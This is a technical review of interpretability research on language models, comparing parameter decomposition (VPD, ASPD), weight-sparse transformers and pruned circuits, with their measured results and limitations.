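The adversary does far more damage, which Bushnaq and colleagues measured by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions (zero when they are identical). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 rounds of adjustment, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can make the model much worse than guessing.

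VPD had no clear lead over transcoders when the researchers trained both to match the model's final output, though its increases in loss were more consistent. VPD did clearly better when they trained only VPD that way and trained the transcoders to match activity at each layer. In that comparison, they replaced all four MLP blocks, and VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, however they counted the parts.

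| Method | Each layer receives the original activity | Each layer receives earlier layers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activity | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders in the second row had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so each was accurate only when used with the others it was trained with. VPD's components have less of this problem, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine descriptions.

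The pieces are also fairly easy to interpret. In an intruder test, a language model has to pick out the one passage in which a piece isn't important from several in which it is. VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

Transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones when given more capacity. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (counted slightly differently from above) whether it had half or four times the usual capacity. But the pieces themselves varied when the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starts. The closest matches between whole pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. The u and v vectors alone scored 0.48 and 0.52. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders 0.61.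 Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions.

### Attention spread over several heads

Wang and colleagues treated each attention head in GPT-2 as a unit. VPD instead decomposes the matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so one piece can act in several heads, and most of the attention pieces do.

In the model's second layer, many heads attend strongly to the preceding token. One piece in the query matrix (which determines what a token looks for) and one in the key matrix (which determines what can match it) account for much of this behaviour. Both matter at almost every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

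Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with a key piece for "it", mainly in one head and slightly in another, to detect phrases such as "it is". The match is too broad, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which an engineer who knew only the label "detects 'it is'" would not expect.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest pieces of the model needed for this prediction. They found six when the pieces only had to predict "her" with everything else absent, and 150 when the prediction also had to survive random and adversarial removals. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set of pieces.

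| Circuit | Other pieces absent | Other pieces at random strengths | Other pieces chosen by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths that are easy to interpret. On the first path, two MLP pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and two attention pieces in the last layer carry the word's female gender to the next token. Removing the last attention piece from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". One of the MLP pieces also responds in other contexts, such as scientific text, so it is not specific to women. On the second path, two MLP pieces in the third layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise the score of words like "her".

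The small circuit also works on "The lady lost". For "The prince lost", the researchers found a different circuit of six pieces, whose attention path is less specific to gender. Given the princess sentence, that circuit outputs "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

These are real parts of the computation, but the small circuit leaves out whatever suppresses other predictions. This omission is also why the circuit can be more confident than the full model, as Wang and colleagues' circuit was on sentences with two repeated names.

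A second example shows that the usual test, removing components from the full model, can be misleading. The model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention pieces in the second layer lowers this to 0.015. But when everything outside a circuit for the same prediction is already absent, the probability stays near 1 after the same pieces are removed.

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits, since few of them use an adversary. The doubt seems justified for claims that a circuit is the whole explanation, but claims that it is sufficient can still be true.

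Even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, because the adversary lowers its prediction to 0.443. The researchers also connect the pieces in an attribution graph for each prompt, but they point out that nobody could compute the model's output from it, because it doesn't show how the pieces combine inside the MLP neurons.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a component has only one function, an engineer should be able to change that function without disturbing others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six components in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one component's output vector u with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

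To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. They ran the same comparison for LoRA, a standard method that learns a small adjustment to a matrix from examples. LoRA trained on ten examples changed predictions near emoticons less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on general text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to it, so a typical edit would probably work less well.

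The researchers note that one likely cause of side effects is the layer between the edited matrix and the output. Another likely cause is that causal importance exists only in the decomposition. The real model does not turn a piece off when its importance is zero, so any small value of v·h on ordinary text now adds a little of the new direction. Training with the adversary does not protect against this, because it tests pieces at strengths between 0 and 1 and never with a different u.

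*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a hackathon project that used the same decomposition to fine-tune the model on German. Results improved once the author restricted training to the one component whose label mentioned only German. Like the emoticon edit, this is some evidence that the components correspond to real structure in the model.

### Results on larger models

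Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. They compared it with their own method, ASPD, which learns the pieces of the matrix together with features of the model's activity and switches each piece on when its feature is active. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix rather than the output of the whole model.

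The table shows accuracy on the intruder test, where guessing gives 20%, and a score for edits. In each edit, Cao and colleagues removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the edit did no better than removing random pieces.

| Model | Intruder test, VPD | Intruder test, ASPD | Edits, VPD | Edits, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
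| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as random collections of text, and ignoring low importance values did not help. This is a serious reason to doubt that VPD works at scale, although the result comes from the developers of a competing method. VPD also needs careful tuning for each model, and Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose all of a model's matrices together.

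ASPD scores better but requires less of its pieces. Cao and colleagues dropped the penalties that make the pieces add up to the original weights and remain removable in any combination, because those penalties gave mixed or worse results. ASPD can still find known mechanisms. When applied to all of GPT-2 small, it found pieces in the duplicate-token and induction heads that feed an S-inhibition head, as Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit predicts.

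### What robustness to removal can guarantee

The third property is nearly a contract. It would guarantee that if the pieces marked as important on an input are at full strength, the output stays close to the original, whatever happens to the other pieces. If this guarantee held, an engineer could ignore thousands of them on that input without looking inside.

However, the evidence for it is a failed search, and a longer search often succeeds, as the jump in KL divergence from 0.83 to 40.2 shows. The adversary's search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, whereas Gross and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the damage from the unexplained parts of their small transformer. In these tests the adversary also had to use the same removals for all 128 passages in a batch, so a search tailored to one passage could do more damage, and the passages are only a sample of possible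 inputs.

The precondition is also hard to inspect. Based on its published dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times the number of weights it helps to explain. Its input includes activity from the whole model and the whole passage, including later tokens. Nobody has a simple rule for when a given piece will matter. Even with the guarantee, an engineer would know only that the other pieces can be ignored, and would still need a separate description of what the important ones do.

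Complete robustness to removing unneeded pieces may be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each add 0.1 to a score and another 100 each subtract 0.1. They cancel, and removing a random selection changes the score little, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises it by 10. Superposition would produce this kind of noise even in a good decomposition, and no engineer would remove exactly those pieces by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that people are likely to make in practice. That is reasonable for research, but a safety guarantee would require defining those removals precisely.

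### Scale, cost and whether the mechanisms exist

In their post, the researchers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In their paper, they are more cautious and expect new problems in larger models. Decomposition already takes a lot of computation. It took 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model, but the importance network had to process all of them. Because of that network's size, training it alone would have needed roughly twice the computation of training the original model. The researchers suggest decomposing a model only for the kind of text someone wants to study, which might take much less computation.

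Rank-one pieces of single matrices are also smaller than most things an engineer would call a module, so someone has to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that tend to matter at the same token. This grouping can't capture a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens, such as an induction head, where the query and key pieces may never matter at the same position. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it, because single pieces were usually easy enough to interpret.

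The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that if this were false, a network could not be separated into functional units. They add in a footnote that this presupposes that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

A reader of their post worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find a mechanism that is almost always active, as it did with attention to the previous token, but would have trouble separating many such circuits in the same layer.

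## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Parameter decomposition is applied to a model that has already been trained. Researchers can instead constrain training so that the model's components are easier to separate. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues penalized interaction between clusters, and a one-layer transformer still learned modular addition perfectly with every matrix fully divided into clusters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI while forcing almost all of the weights to be exactly zero.

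### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models end with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

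Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream. Rotating the stream makes no difference in an ordinary transformer, but here it would fill the matrices with nonzero weights and break the constraint. The constraint therefore favors using individual channels for individual concepts. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes another advantage, that a weight-sparse model has no interference weights like the millions Turner and colleagues found.

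### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. It might have to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, or whether one bracket or two should close a list.

For each task, they prune the model to a small circuit of nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. They learn a mask much as Csordás and colleagues did, but theirs keeps or deletes whole nodes instead of single weights. The mask is the same for all prompts and tokens, and a deleted node is frozen at its average activity on ordinary code. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

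At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. When the researchers deleted only a sparse circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so on average the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient for the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges. If a circuit keeps ten channels and four neurons that read from them, it has 40 edges between them in a dense model, where no weight is zero, but might have five in a sparse model. Dense models therefore don't necessarily use 16 times as many neurons and channels for each task.

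### Closing a string

In the simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues studied by hand, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) divides the computation into four steps:

1. The embeddings mark single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another.
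2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to choose where to attend. The final token therefore attends to the opening quote, skips the words in between, and copies the classifier's value.
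4. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote.

Just two numbers per token connect the MLP block and the attention head. Some nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. On ordinary code, the channel that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this channel as a good example, and not every node has such a clear pattern.

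The circuit is still connected to the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The description is also slightly simplified, because it treats the signal that the final token uses to find the quote as a constant. Making that signal constant on ordinary code raised the loss by about 18% as much as setting it to zero did, so the real signal varies a little.

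### A failure on long lists

The bracket-counting circuit is more complicated. The model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]", and Gao and colleagues found that it does this in three steps. First, the embedding marks each opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then averages these marks by attending about equally to every token so far, and writes the average to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. Finally, a head in layer 4 produces a strong output, which favours "]]", only when the average is high enough.

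Averaging is an odd way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07.

| Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | "]" (right) |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]]" (right) |
| 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]" (wrong) |

The numbers in the table are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model, which stopped closing nested lists correctly once the lists were long. They also predicted the opposite error. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment raise the average, and when such a comment came before a flat list, the model answered "]]".

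Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This is a rare case in which a description of a network's parts predicted an error that nobody had looked for, first in that network and then in others. The shared failure is weaker evidence that the dense models contain the same circuit, since any method based on averaging would get worse as the text grew longer.

Gao and colleagues produced this tidy description partly by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling two of the remaining nodes to compensate. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out have 1,217 connections in total, compared with 283 for the six channels in the description. A contract for this circuit would also need a limit on list length, and a few measured failures don't establish a limit that is safe for every list.

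Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They only partly explain the circuit for a third task, tracking whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place that defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

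### The price of legibility

For a model of a given total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because the nonzero weights can go in more places. Longer training improved capability but generally made the circuits larger.

Wider models would be an attractive solution if they took less computation, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues argue that even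 a chip designed for sparse models could not close the gap, because it would need extra space for the wiring that routes each weight individually.

Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They would like to build a series of legible models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use them to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger dense models. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as a further limitation of the method.

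That plan assumes that sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. The evidence so far is that both fail on long lists and both have trouble predicting the same tokens. The second finding is weak evidence about mechanisms, because a token in unpredictable text can be hard for any model to predict.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", one before each attention block and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

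Besides training for accurate conversion between the two models, the researchers run hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. They train the sparse model so that these hybrids match the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose which model supplies each block. Training covers only the hybrids that switch once, so it doesn't directly ensure that hybrids with more switches also match the dense model.

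Gao and colleagues tested the bridges with two edits. In the first, they changed a sparse channel that classifies quotation marks from its "double" value to its "single" value and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second edit concerned lines that end in "True", where "while True" needs a colon next and "return True" needs a new line. Changing a sparse channel from its "return" value to its "while" value made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was smaller.

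These results are preliminary, as Gao and colleagues say. They picked both channels by hand, and the edits show that a direction in the dense model's activity affects the answer in the expected way, much as edits with probes did for Othello-GPT, but not that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues suggest that, if bridges can be made to work, researchers could train a sparse model on just one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything.

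Another approach is to make the dense model itself sparser after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, so that each head attends to fewer tokens while the model performs about as well as before. In GPT-2, the new attention patterns matched the strongest parts of the original patterns more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The researchers expected this, because they want the model to reorganise its computation. The sparser model is easier to interpret, but its circuits don't reliably show how the original model works.

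### Circuits that pruning creates

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, even though Drori measured size in nodes instead of edges. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns, but only two of them did on a task about question marks.

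Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the full model does. One test used a nonsense task, in which the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and after the same sentence about Rita it was "when". No well-trained language model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed fewer nodes, about 10, but the nonsense result shows that a small, accurate circuit can exist for something the model never does.

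Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was pruned. One node responded positively to male names in the full model, but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero everywhere except at the name.

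The most worrying result came from a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when mia was at the park, leo urged her". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people have different genders. On these, a circuit can succeed by correctly matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, a shortcut that fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori ran pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the shortcut and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, so anyone who trusted them would predict failures that the model doesn't have.

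Drori replaced the activity of deleted nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits in these models, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, with about 100 nodes needed for choosing a pronoun. The criticism therefore applies more to small pruned circuits in general than to the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. They checked their descriptions of those nodes by patching, and the prediction about long lists held in the full model. The 16-fold figure is more open to the criticism because it depends on automatic pruning across all 20 tasks.

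One likely cause is the rescaling step before the model's output, which also explains some of the self-repair in language models. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so rescaling magnifies whatever the circuit adds, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Drori tried to prevent this by fixing the rescaling at the full model's values. The resulting circuits were much larger, and they handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the rescaling is not a complete remedy.

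Drori mainly recommends judging circuits by more than size and accuracy, designing a pruning method around a measure of faithfulness, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. A comment on the post suggests adversarial removal, as in VPD. Gao and colleagues point to causal scrubbing, in which an irrelevant node must be replaceable with any value it takes on other inputs. This is stricter than replacing the node with its average. If a node is always either 1 or −1, its average might be 0, and a circuit could work at 0 but fail at both real values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

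### Short descriptions of single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without pruning a circuit for a chosen task. They asked whether a short description can predict where a weight matters. For each weight studied, they set it to zero, found the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 small Python functions meant to identify those tokens.

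A good function has to identify the places where the weight matters and exclude the others. Suppose removing a weight raises the total loss by 10. If restoring the weight only where the function applies removes 9 of the 10, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else removes 1, the inverse is 0.1. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

which is 0.9 here. The researchers count a weight as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

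They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks of four models. The stricter test in the last column requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

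The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which lies between the two columns. The share also depends on which language model writes the functions, and stronger ones raise it by up to 30 percentage points. But the sparse models did better every time, and Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the constraint on the weights is a plausible reason for the gap between them.

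One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost exactly where the code contains "import" or "from". Descriptions of other weights reveal differences that a label for a whole neuron would hide. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that looks like a detector of speech verbs has six input weights that respond to words such as "said" and "whispered", and three others that reduce its activity on words such as "thought" and "believed".

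Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which need none. Under the stricter test, at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights have no adequate description. Some of these might have a simple role that the functions can't express, because the functions use only nearby tokens. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, and one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

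A successful description shows where a weight matters, but not what the weight computes there. The new samples also came from the same kind of text as the original, so the results don't show whether the descriptions would hold on unusual inputs.
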